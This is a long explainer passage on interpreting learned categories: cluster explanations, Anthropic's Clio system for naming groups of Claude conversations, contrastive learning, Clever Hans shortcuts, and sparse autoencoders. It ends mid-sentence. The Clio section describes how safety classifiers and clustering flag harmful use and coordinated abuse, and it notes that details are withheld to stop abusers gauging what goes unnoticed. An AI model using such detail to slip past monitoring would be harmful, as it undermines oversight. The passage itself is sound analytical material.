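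The method is most useful when k-means runs on embeddings. Kauffmann and colleagues add their two layers to the network that produces the embeddings and trace the score through the whole network, without retraining. If a shop groups customers by the text of their emails, it can see which words mattered. This only partly reveals a hidden criterion, because a highlight on "refund" does not show whether the network responded to the demand for money, the angry tone that often comes with it or something else about the sentence.

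### Rules that summarise a group

Scores for single items also don't show what the members of a group have in common. General methods such as LIME and Shapley values, which score features for other kinds of model, have the same limitation. Ofek (2024) points out in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* that using these methods for clustering requires training a second model to predict the groups and then finding a way to combine the explanations of its predictions.

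Cluster-Explorer searches for a short rule instead. It needs only the original table and the finished groups, and it rates each rule in three ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of the group's members that fit the rule.
- **Separation error** is the share of the items fitting the rule that belong to other groups.
- **Conciseness** is 1 divided by the number of conditions in the rule.

The program divides numerical features into intervals, looks for combinations of conditions that most of a group's members meet, and discards those that too many non-members also meet. It keeps the rules that no other rule beats on all three measures.

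In Ofek's main example, an analyst divides people from a well-known census dataset into three groups. For one group, the program returns the rule "aged between 16 and 35, with an education level between 4 and 13", with 92% coverage and a 4% separation error. If the group had 1,000 members, the rule would fit 920 of them and about 38 outsiders. It would not explain why the other 80 members are in the group. Ofek's sample of the group includes an unmarried woman of 41, who is too old for the rule.

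Ofek tested the program on 98 groupings, which five clustering algorithms produced from 19 datasets, and reports that it explained them better and faster than four alternatives did. The test left out poor-quality groupings, so it shows how well rules describe fairly distinct groups. Groups that blend into one another are likely to be harder to describe.

Even a rule with perfect scores may not be the one that formed the group. All three customers in the high group have waited at least three weeks and complained at least three times, and nobody in the low group has done both. A rule requiring both has 100% coverage and no separation error, but it sorts new customers differently from k-means, as do the trees.

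| Rule for the high group | Current customers in the wrong group | New customer: 8 weeks, 0 complaints | New customer: 4 weeks, 4 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means: weeks + complaints above 6 | 0 | High | High |
| Tree with two leaves: more than 4.5 weeks | 1 | High | Low |
| Tree with three leaves: more than 4.5 weeks or more than 4.5 complaints | 0 | High | Low |
| Summary: at least 3 weeks and at least 3 complaints | 0 | Low | High |

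*Interpretable Clustering*, a survey by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes the same three groups of points in several ways, including a tree, a set of rules and a set of typical members. All of these descriptions look reasonable on the plotted points, but they would give different results for a new point at (5, 1). The tree would put it in group 1, the rules would put it in no group, and the nearest typical member is that of group 2. This doesn't matter if people only want an overview of existing members, but it matters a great deal if a company plans to use the description to make decisions about new customers or to tell an existing customer why she got no discount.

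### What would move a customer to another group?

A customer who got no discount may care more about how to leave her group than about what its members have in common. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have put her in a different group. *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* (Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer who could qualify for premium offers by buying wine from the company's store instead of a local winery.

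The customer who last ordered six weeks ago and complained three times would move to the low group if she had ordered less than three weeks ago. She would also move if she had ordered four weeks ago and complained once. Fewer complaints alone would not move her, since even with none she would be exactly on the boundary. These statements follow from the k-means rule, so they are accurate as long as the centres don't move. If many customers act on them and the shop runs k-means again, the centres will move, and the statements may no longer be true.

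For groups with more complicated boundaries, a program has to search for changes that move an item into the target group. Spagnol and colleagues prefer small changes to few features that bring the item well into the group. A simple search checks only whether the item has reached the group, so a change that brings it close scores no better than one that leaves it far away. Spagnol and colleagues instead use a score that rises gradually as the item approaches the group. On five datasets, searches using the gradual score found counterfactuals for more items than the simple search did.

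Most clustering algorithms cannot place a new item without forming all the groups again, and an altered customer is in effect a new item. Spagnol and colleagues' general method avoids this problem by training a separate classifier on a selection of typical and unusual members from each group, then using its estimates to guide the search. The method therefore works with almost any clustering algorithm, but its advice can be wrong wherever the classifier's groupings differ from the original ones.

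### Names written by a language model

All these explanations rely on features that people can read. When the items are texts, a language model can read the members of a group and write a name for it. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) does this for conversations with Claude. A small model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants help with, in at most two sentences and without private details. Another model turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, and k-means divides the embeddings into as many as several thousand groups.

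A larger model then receives 50 random summaries from a group, along with the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. To distinguish the group from its neighbours, the model writes a short description and a name of at most ten words, such as "Assist with high school math homework". Finally, it arranges the groups in a hierarchy and names the higher levels. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about 49 dollars.

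Reviewers checked the names by hand and judged 99% of them accurate for 100 groups of ordinary conversations, and 96% for 83 groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. The most common fault in the groups of flagged conversations was a name that described the type of harm too vaguely.

Another test used 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad subjects. Clio formed its own small groups, and Claude then assigned each group to one of the 20 subjects. This put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On artificial conversations about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. Claude also wrote the artificial conversations, so they may have been easier for it to sort than real ones. When Clio chose the broad subjects itself, it put many questions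 about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a name that is correct but covers two unrelated things.

These checks show that the names usually fit, much as coverage and separation error do for a rule, but not that the named property is why the conversations were grouped together. The model that writes the name is not given the embeddings or the centres. It looks for something that the 50 summaries share, while k-means compares distances across 768 numbers whose meaning nobody has stated. If most summaries about homework also have a similar sentence structure, that structure may have helped to form the group, but the model would be unlikely to include it in the name.

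The groups also depend on the question asked at the start. Tamkin and colleagues note that asking about a user's style of prompting instead of the topic would place different conversations close together. They describe conversations as a continuum without clearly separate groups, in which k-means marks out neighbourhoods. A group's name can therefore suggest a sharper boundary than exists, and a conversation near the edge might fit the neighbouring group's name just as well. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because people could use it to work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

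For many purposes, a fitting name is enough. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them. Staff needed the group's name only to know where to look. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's results as leads to check further, and Anthropic does not automatically act against users based on groups alone.

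Clio has also helped to find faults in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Some groups contained many flagged conversations that Claude separately rated as harmless, including requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers reacted to the CVs' personal details, which also appear in attempts to track people. The researchers could tell from the groups' names which conversations the classifiers got wrong, but they could only guess why.

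Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes using Clio for research and for studying how people use the company's products. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that Anthropic has also given aggregate findings from conversations to research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. If these findings include machine-written cluster names, researchers who cannot read the conversations have to trust that the names fit.

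To test whether a group's name matches the criterion for membership, a researcher would have to vary the named property separately from everything else. For a group named "help with tax returns", she could write some summaries about tax in unusual wording and others about different subjects in the group's usual wording, then see which ones k-means puts in the group. Anthropic's artificial conversations came close to such a test. They varied in language, tone and length, and Clio still sorted most of them by subject. But Clio had already reduced each conversation to a short English summary before grouping them, and the test covered only 20 broad subjects, not the thousands of narrow groups that carry the names.

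## What changes when the system learns its own features?

When the shop grouped its customers by weeks and complaints, people had picked both columns. If a shop runs k-means on embeddings instead, the features come from a neural network, which has often learned them without labels. In *self-supervised learning*, according to *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), a model creates its training signal from the data, so experts no longer design the features by hand. People still choose the task that provides the signal, and the task affects which items count as similar.

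### Two crops of one photograph

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, trained a network to recognise which pictures come from the same photograph. Their method, SimCLR, takes a batch of photographs and makes two altered copies of each by cropping it at random, changing its colours and blurring it. The network turns every copy into an embedding. For a copy *i* with its partner *j*, the loss is

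loss = −ln [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where the sum covers every other copy *k* in the batch, including the partner. Here *s* is the similarity of two embeddings, from −1 to 1, and τ is a positive number that the designers choose. The loss is low if a copy is much more similar to its partner than to anything else.

In a batch of two photographs, with τ = 0.5, a copy might have a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 to both copies of the other photograph. The fraction is then about 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If both photographs show garbage trucks and the network gives all the copies a similarity of 0.8 to one another, the fraction falls to one third and the loss rises to 1.10. Training will then push the two trucks apart, because without labels the procedure has to treat every other photograph as something different.

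Photographs of similar things still tend to get similar embeddings, probably because they share properties that survive cropping and recolouring, such as the shape of a wheel. Chen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. A simple classifier on top of SimCLR's embeddings reached 76.5% accuracy, as good as a standard network trained on the labels throughout.

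The quality of the embeddings depends heavily on the choice of alterations. With cropping alone, the network could match the pairs almost perfectly, but its embeddings were poor for recognising objects. Chen and colleagues suspect that it was comparing colours, since two crops of one photograph usually have similar ones. Random recolouring removes this shortcut. When they raised its strength from an eighth of the standard level to the full level, a classifier's accuracy on the embeddings rose from 59.6% to 63.2%.

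A network that learns to ignore colour will do badly at tasks where colour matters, such as telling red cars from yellow ones, an example Xiao, Wang and colleagues give in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020). In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021), embeddings with less information about colour did worse on images of flowers and food. Ignoring colour can also harm clustering without harming classification. In *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021), recolouring the images slightly improved classification but made the embeddings worse for clustering, so the researchers left it out.

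Choosing the alterations is therefore roughly like the shop's decision to leave out a column. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that designers routinely shift the hue of training images even though later tasks, such as identifying birds, need colour. They usually avoid turning every image grey because they want to keep some colour information, but nobody can tell from a list of the alterations how much of it the finished embeddings contain. Xiao and colleagues make this easier to control by training several embeddings side by side, each sensitive to one kind of alteration.

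Captions can replace the second crop. CLIP, the model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network embeds the image, another embeds the text, and training makes the embeddings of matching pairs more similar than those of mismatched ones. Two images then tend to have similar embeddings if similar captions would suit them. A company name on the side of a truck can help identify the right caption, so this training favours features that respond to printed words.

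### Clusters as training targets

Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, made clustering itself the training task. Their method, DeepCluster, repeats a short cycle:

1. The network turns every photograph into an embedding.
2. K-means divides the embeddings into groups.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict each photograph's group number, as if it were a label.
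4. The adjusted network produces new embeddings, and k-means forms new groups from them.

The network starts with random weights, but its embeddings still contain some information because the architecture responds to local patterns in an image. Caron and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet with such embeddings, where guessing gives 0.1%. DeepCluster builds on this weak signal over 500 rounds. Without precautions, the cycle could end in a useless solution, such as one group containing every photograph, which the network can predict without using the image. Caron and colleagues prevent this by splitting another group whenever one becomes empty, and by training on equal numbers of photographs from each group.

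In ordinary k-means, the distances stay fixed while the groups change. In DeepCluster, the groups also change the distances, so they partly determine the criterion used to form them. With time measured in weeks, k-means separates the first shop's four customers left from right. The squared distances to the group centers then add up to 9, against 16 for separating top from bottom. Suppose a network then learns to predict the left and right groups. Only the weeks help, so it might stretch the weeks by half and shrink the complaints by half. The totals are now 2.25 and 36, and the left-right division looks much clearer than before.

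If the shop had recorded time in fortnights, k-means would at first have separated top from bottom, with a squared error of 4 against 9 for the other split. The same kind of training would then stretch the complaints axis, changing the errors to 1 and 20.25. The shop would see two well-separated groups with either unit of time, but the choice of unit would determine which groups they were. A wide gap in a learned embedding is therefore weak evidence that the groups existed before training.

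DeepCluster is less circular than this example. Caron and colleagues rescale the embeddings before each clustering to stop one direction from dominating, although the network can still drop a property that doesn't help to predict the groups. The network must also predict the groups from the pixels of 1.3 million photographs. Caron and colleagues found that the groups matched ImageNet's labels more closely as training went on, even though the training cycle never used those labels.

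On a scale from 0, for unrelated groupings, to 1, where one grouping determines the other, the agreement between one round's groups and the next round's also rose, but it stayed below 0.8. A significant share of the photographs kept changing groups, so their final group depended on when training stopped.

Human categories also influenced the result indirectly. Caron and colleagues removed colour from the images before training, because otherwise most units in the first layer responded only to colour, which matters little for recognising objects. They chose their settings by testing how well the network classified objects in another, labelled collection. The network did best on that test with 10,000 groups, ten times the number of categories in ImageNet.

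### Right for the wrong reasons

A learned similarity can agree with a human category and still depend on something other than what people use to recognise that category. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to its handler's unintentional cues. Researchers now use the horse's name for models that are right for the wrong reasons. *Model Science* (2025) mentions an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag that was common in photographs of them.

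In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for this effect in models that learn without labels for the final task. They used a method called BiLRP to find out why a model treats two images as similar. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the following figures come from the 2024 preprint.)

They calculate similarity by multiplying each number in one embedding by the corresponding number in the other and adding the products. Layer-wise relevance propagation can divide each of these numbers among the regions of its image. BiLRP does this for both images and multiplies the shares:

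contribution of regions p and q = Σₖ (share of p in number k of image 1) × (share of q in number k of image 2)

Suppose two X-ray scans have the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. In the first scan, printed letters contribute 2 to the first number, and the lungs contribute the other 1 and all of the second number. In the second scan, the first number comes entirely from letters and the second from the lungs. The letters in the two scans account for 2 × 2 = 4 of the similarity, and the lungs account for 1 × 1 = 1. The remaining 1 × 2 = 2 comes from multiplying the first scan's lung contribution by the second scan's letter contribution.

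Real images have too many pairs of pixels to display, so Kauffmann and colleagues combine pixels into patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most. They do not need to suspect a particular flaw in advance, but a person still has to recognise what the connected patches show.

### X-rays, trucks and fish

For a test on COVID-19, Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 chest X-rays that one hospital had collected before the pandemic with 535 scans from a public GitHub collection, of which 342 were positive for COVID-19 and 193 were negative. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on radiology images, turned the scans into embeddings, and a simple classifier learned to separate positive scans from negative ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the positive and negative scans, was 88.6%.

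On the GitHub scans alone, balanced accuracy was only 75.2%. The classifier correctly classified all the hospital scans in the test, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of GitHub's negative scans. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive scans to text on the images. Markings in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. GitHub's negative scans had different markings from the hospital's, so the classifier often mistook them for positive ones.

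All the hospital scans were negative, so recognising where a scan came from was enough to classify it correctly, and the overall accuracy hid the problem. The 40% is uncertain because it represents ten mistakes on only 25 negative scans from GitHub, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a more direct test that found the same kind of fault, in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs and the performance of some COVID-19 classifiers was unaffected.

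Kauffmann and colleagues then tested general image models on eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks depended partly on a logo in the lower left corner. In the fish photographs, CLIP responded to the faces of people holding the fish, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which both learn from pairs of altered copies, responded to the people's bodies. The researchers added a similar logo to every truck photograph in the test. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people in them and reweighted the categories so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the kind of fish.

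| Model | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, which is 18 of the 400 test photographs. Of the errors CLIP made on trucks with the logo, 55% were wrong guesses of "garbage truck", against less than 15% for the other models. This pattern is strong evidence that the logo caused the errors. (The preprint's supplement gives CLIP's accuracy on the original trucks as 85.0% in a table and 86.6% in the text, but the drop is clear either way.)

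The fall in accuracy on the fish is weaker evidence. SimCLR did about as badly on photographs without people, at 78.4%, so the fall alone does not show that people misled it. The pattern of errors is better evidence. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misidentified fish photographed with people, over 70% of their wrong guesses were one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold up in ImageNet's photographs, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

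### Better images, more missed defects

The remaining test was on factory inspection, where a detector learns what good products look like and flags anything unusual. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector that compares a photograph with its nearest neighbours among photographs of good products by adding up the squared differences between their pixels. It had seemed to work well, missing only 4% of defects in the five kinds of product they examined.

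They then changed the program that shrinks the photographs before inspection. The new one improved the images by smoothing out graininess, but the detector now missed 26% of the defects. An analysis of the detector's scores, like the one for the X-rays, traced the misses to this smoothing, because part of each score had come from fine grain all over the image. Suppose the detector flags anything above 10, a scratch adds 6 and the grain adds 5. The detector flags the scratched product because it scores 11. If smoothing reduces the grain's contribution to 2, the same product scores 8 and passes.

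Kauffmann and colleagues simulated this change rather than observing it in a factory. They also chose the five kinds of product, out of 15, because the simple detector did well on them, so the results don't show how common the problem is. But PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, also got worse on these products. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 (1 is perfect).

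### Does the method or the data cause the errors?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that in unsupervised learning, the learning method contributes more to the Clever Hans effect than misleading correlations in the training data, which are the usual explanation. CLIP amplifies text in images because the text helps it match images with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching cropped copies of the same photograph. When a photograph of a fish has a person in the middle, the person survives most crops, so the models can match the copies without using the fish.

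Comparing CLIP with SimCLR does not separate the effect of the task from that of the data, because both differ. CLIP learned from captioned images on the internet, whereas Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR mostly on ImageNet. The defect detectors offer a cleaner comparison, because Kauffmann and colleagues used the same photographs and changed only the formula for adding up differences between pixels. When they added up the plain differences instead of their squares, small differences all over the image counted for more, and smoothing the photographs reduced the F1 score from 0.93 to 0.74. The score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 with squares and from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers.

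*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, made this argument for defect detection alone. It showed that one common type of detector roughly measures how far an image is from the average good image. On wood, the ordinary stripes therefore counted for more than the small holes that were the real defects. More photographs of good wood would not solve this, because the stripes would still vary in position.

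The data still matter for the trucks and the fish. CLIP's learning method made the logo easy for a classifier to use, but associating it with garbage trucks helped only because the two were correlated in the photographs. If logos had been equally common on every kind of truck, the association would not have helped, however strongly CLIP represented them.

If the method is a cause, people can repair the shared model instead of every classifier that uses it. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the groups of units in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy was then the same with and without the logo, at 85.0% with ten groups removed and 81.2% with 20, so removing more groups also destroyed useful information. For the defect detectors, they blurred every image before training and use, which raised the simple detector's F1 score on the smoother photographs from 0.80 to 0.93.

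They report no such repair for the X-ray model or for the fish. Removing text would also harm any later task that depends on reading signs or labels, so repairing the shared model well requires correctly guessing what people will use it for. All their experiments used images, and they leave language models and other kinds of data to future work.

### Features without a name

Once Kauffmann and colleagues had found the printed text, they could say what was wrong, because printed text is something people can name. Humphreys was concerned with a harder case, *representational opacity*, in which a network's learned features may not correspond to any human concept. Ratti (2026) sets out Humphreys's reasons in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A network's representations are implicit, so people have to infer them, often without a known method. They are also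 distributed, with each feature spread over many units and each unit involved in many features. In most scientific models, by contrast, each variable stands for one thing.

In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist who helps prepare brain scans for analysis might choose to measure the thickness of the cortex, and colleagues could question that choice. If a network learns its own features from the same scans, it may use a quantity that has no clear meaning in psychiatry, and psychiatrists would then have no accepted standard by which to question it.

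In such cases, scientists may lose what Ratti calls *epistemic control*, which comes in degrees and depends on two conditions. Scientists meet the *tracking* condition if they can establish that a system conforms to the standards of their field, and the *tracing* condition if they can explain by those standards how it reached its result. The COVID-19 classifier failed the tracking condition because no radiologist would accept the lettering on a scan as a sign of disease.

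Humphreys concluded that computational methods push people away from the centre of science. Ratti thinks this is overstated, because how much control scientists lose depends on their aim. To explain how a cancer develops, a biologist has to match the parts of a model to genes, proteins and the relations between them, which Ratti considers impossible for large machine-learning models in cancer genomics. But if the aim is only to sort tumours into types, the biologist can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing what its features mean.

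People also keep control of much else in the system, such as which data it uses and whether a missed tumour counts as worse than a false alarm. Ratti accepts that the models can also influence people. Biologists who adopt them may shift from explaining cancer to classifying it, simply because the models are better suited to classification.

The COVID-19 test suggests that comparing outputs with clinical measurements is harder than Ratti's example implies. The classifier agreed well with the diagnoses overall but failed on negative scans from GitHub. The comparison restores control only if it includes data on which the shortcut fails, and scientists may not know which data those are until they have identified the shortcut.

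Some learned features do match concepts that people already use. DeepCluster's groups increasingly agreed with ImageNet's categories, which include species such as the tench and the great white shark, so some groups may match zoological categories. Caron and colleagues measured agreement over all 1,000 categories together, which doesn't show which ones matched. In the network's last convolutional layer, some units responded mainly to particular kinds of object. Others seemed to respond to a blurred background or to depth of field, which are photographic concepts that nobody had trained the network to recognize.

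These examples do not refute Humphreys, who claimed only that some features may have no human counterpart. An apparent match can also be misleading. A unit that responds to nearly every photograph of a coho salmon may be responding to the angler holding it. To find out, a researcher would need photographs of salmon without anglers and of anglers with other fish.

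## Can the categories inside a language model be identified?

To use the salmon test, a researcher must already have a unit to examine and a guess about what it responds to. In a language model, a single neuron is usually a poor choice of unit. Researchers had hoped to study neurons one at a time, but as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. If the same neuron is active for legal citations and for recipes, a researcher cannot tell from its activity which of the two the model has recognised.

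### More features than dimensions

One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model can store more learned features than it has units, because each feature is a direction across many units. Suppose a tiny model has two units and has to represent whether a text is about law, cooking or football. It can use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

law = (1, 0), cooking = (−0.5, 0.87), football = (−0.5, −0.87)

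The two numbers are the outputs of the two units. Researchers call a list of outputs like this an *activation*. The next layer calculates a feature's value by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

| The text is about | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for law | Reading for cooking | Reading for football |
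|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Law and cooking | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a text covers one subject, every reading is exact, even though neither unit stands for a single subject. Unit 1, for example, has the same output for cooking and football. When a text covers two subjects, the readings fall by half, and when it covers all three, the directions cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together, which is a reasonable expectation for language because most subjects are absent from most sentences. Larger models can also fit thousands of features with little interference, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the example.

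### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers have to look for directions, and they don't know in advance which ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that they train to find them. It takes an activation *x* from one layer of a finished language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and processes it in two steps:

1. The encoder turns *x* into a longer list, **f** = σ(W₁x + b₁).
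2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list, x̂ = W₂**f** + b₂.

The numbers in **f** are called *latents*. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's weights, and the function σ sets most of the latents to zero. Each latent has its own direction in W₂, and the decoder multiplies every active latent by its direction and adds up the results. Leask and colleagues give the loss that training reduces, which in its main terms is

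loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(**f**)

The squared distance measures how badly the autoencoder has rebuilt the activation. S(**f**) grows as more latents become active, and λ sets its weight in the loss.

The law text shows why the penalty is necessary. An autoencoder with latents for law, cooking and football can rebuild (1, 0) perfectly from one unit of law. But the three directions add up to zero, so two units of law, one of cooking and one of football also give (1, 0). If S is the sum of the latents and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for the short description and 0.4 for the long one. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each activation.

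At this point the latents are numbered but have no descriptions. To describe a latent, researchers collect passages that activate it and look for what they have in common, either by reading them or by asking a language model. They can test the description by having a model use it alone to predict which new passages will activate the latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not for each test. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the better descriptions, "adverbs that express frequency", scored 0.94. As with Clio's names for groups of conversations, a good score shows only that the description fits.

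### The same data, a different list

If the latents were the model's own categories, a second autoencoder ought to find them again. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. Because latents come in no particular order, an algorithm first paired them off so that the directions within the pairs were as similar as possible on average. A latent counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (This means an angle of at most about 45 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions.)

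Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents, out of about 32,000 in each. For the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in any one of the nine still had no match in the other eight.

Burrell retrained the digit network itself, whereas the language model here stayed the same. The pairing also shows that the two lists differ in more than their order, so they are different descriptions of the same model.

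Some unmatched latents still respond to recognizable categories. In one autoencoder, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder would have seen no sign of the legal category. On average, though, the descriptions of widely shared latents scored higher.

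The number of latents also changes the list. Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete list of items that cannot be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller list had missed some information altogether.

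Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the latents' directions to see whether latents could be divided. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Yet a larger list of latents is not simply a more detailed version of a smaller one, because it can also include combinations of the smaller list's categories. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to represent a blue square. An autoencoder with nine latents can have one for every combination, and needs only one. Because training rewards having fewer active latents, it favours the list that includes "blue square", whether or not the network uses blue squares as a category.

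The number of latents therefore has much the same effect as the number of groups in k-means. Leask and colleagues call the choice subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Better autoencoders and more data

The differences might also mean that the autoencoders are not good enough yet. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines what a good one would have to achieve. *Identifiability* generally means that the evidence supports only one answer, so repeated analyses recover the same structure. Under the paper's definition, autoencoders trained separately on unlimited data must learn nearly the same directions, ignoring order and sign, and activate nearly the same latents for the same input.

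Fixing the directions of an autoencoder's latents does not necessarily determine which latents activate. Suppose four latents lie in a plane and point east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and in two directions between them, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of east and north, but it is also about 0.75 times the sum of the two directions in between. A TopK autoencoder that may use two latents at a time can rebuild the activation perfectly from either pair. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that two encoders can be equally accurate with the same set of directions but activate different latents.

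They also proved that runs will nearly agree if the reconstruction error is low, latents that occur together have almost perpendicular directions, and the data contains enough different combinations. To get closer to these conditions, they made three changes to a TopK autoencoder. They allowed latents to be negative, so one direction could represent a concept and its opposite. They added a penalty for overlapping directions and replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its output five times.

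The table shows how much the sets of active latents overlapped between separate runs. The score is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. The artificial data combined 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions. DINOv2 is an image model.

| Autoencoder | Artificial data | Pythia 160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
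| With negative latents | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

Each run used 40 latents at a time, so a score of 0.398 means that about 23 were shared, and 0.631 means about 31. The full set of changes gave almost perfect agreement on the artificial data but worse agreement than the standard version on both real models. Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to training difficulties, since the five-step version had the lowest reconstruction error on the real activations. Another possible explanation is that real activations lack the structure of the artificial data, which were built by combining a few directions from a fixed list.

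More data makes the lists more alike. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's test, a TopK variant shared 2% of its latents with the 500-million-token run after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. An older type, which penalises the sum of the latents, shared 28%, 41% and 47%.

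By contrast, the reconstructions were generally very close to those of the large run once training had reached 25 million tokens. An autoencoder can therefore share only a sixth of its latents with another even though both preserve the information the language model needs for its predictions, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that the latents are the right categories.

These percentages don't show how many latents two runs with 500 million tokens each would share. The runs may also have had the same starting weights. In two of the three pairs of latents that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, both latents have the same number, which is unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents. If the starting weights were the same, the differences come from the amount of data alone, and different starting weights would add to them.

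### When a region recurs but its directions do not

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Each started from different weights and had 16,384 latents, 64 of which were active at a time. For every latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar direction. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. This is a better result than Paulo and Belrose's, perhaps because the autoencoders were smaller and the test compared only the decoder directions.

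Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents may still reflect something real. Imagine that one autoencoder has found three directions along the edges of a box, and another has found three that are tilted:

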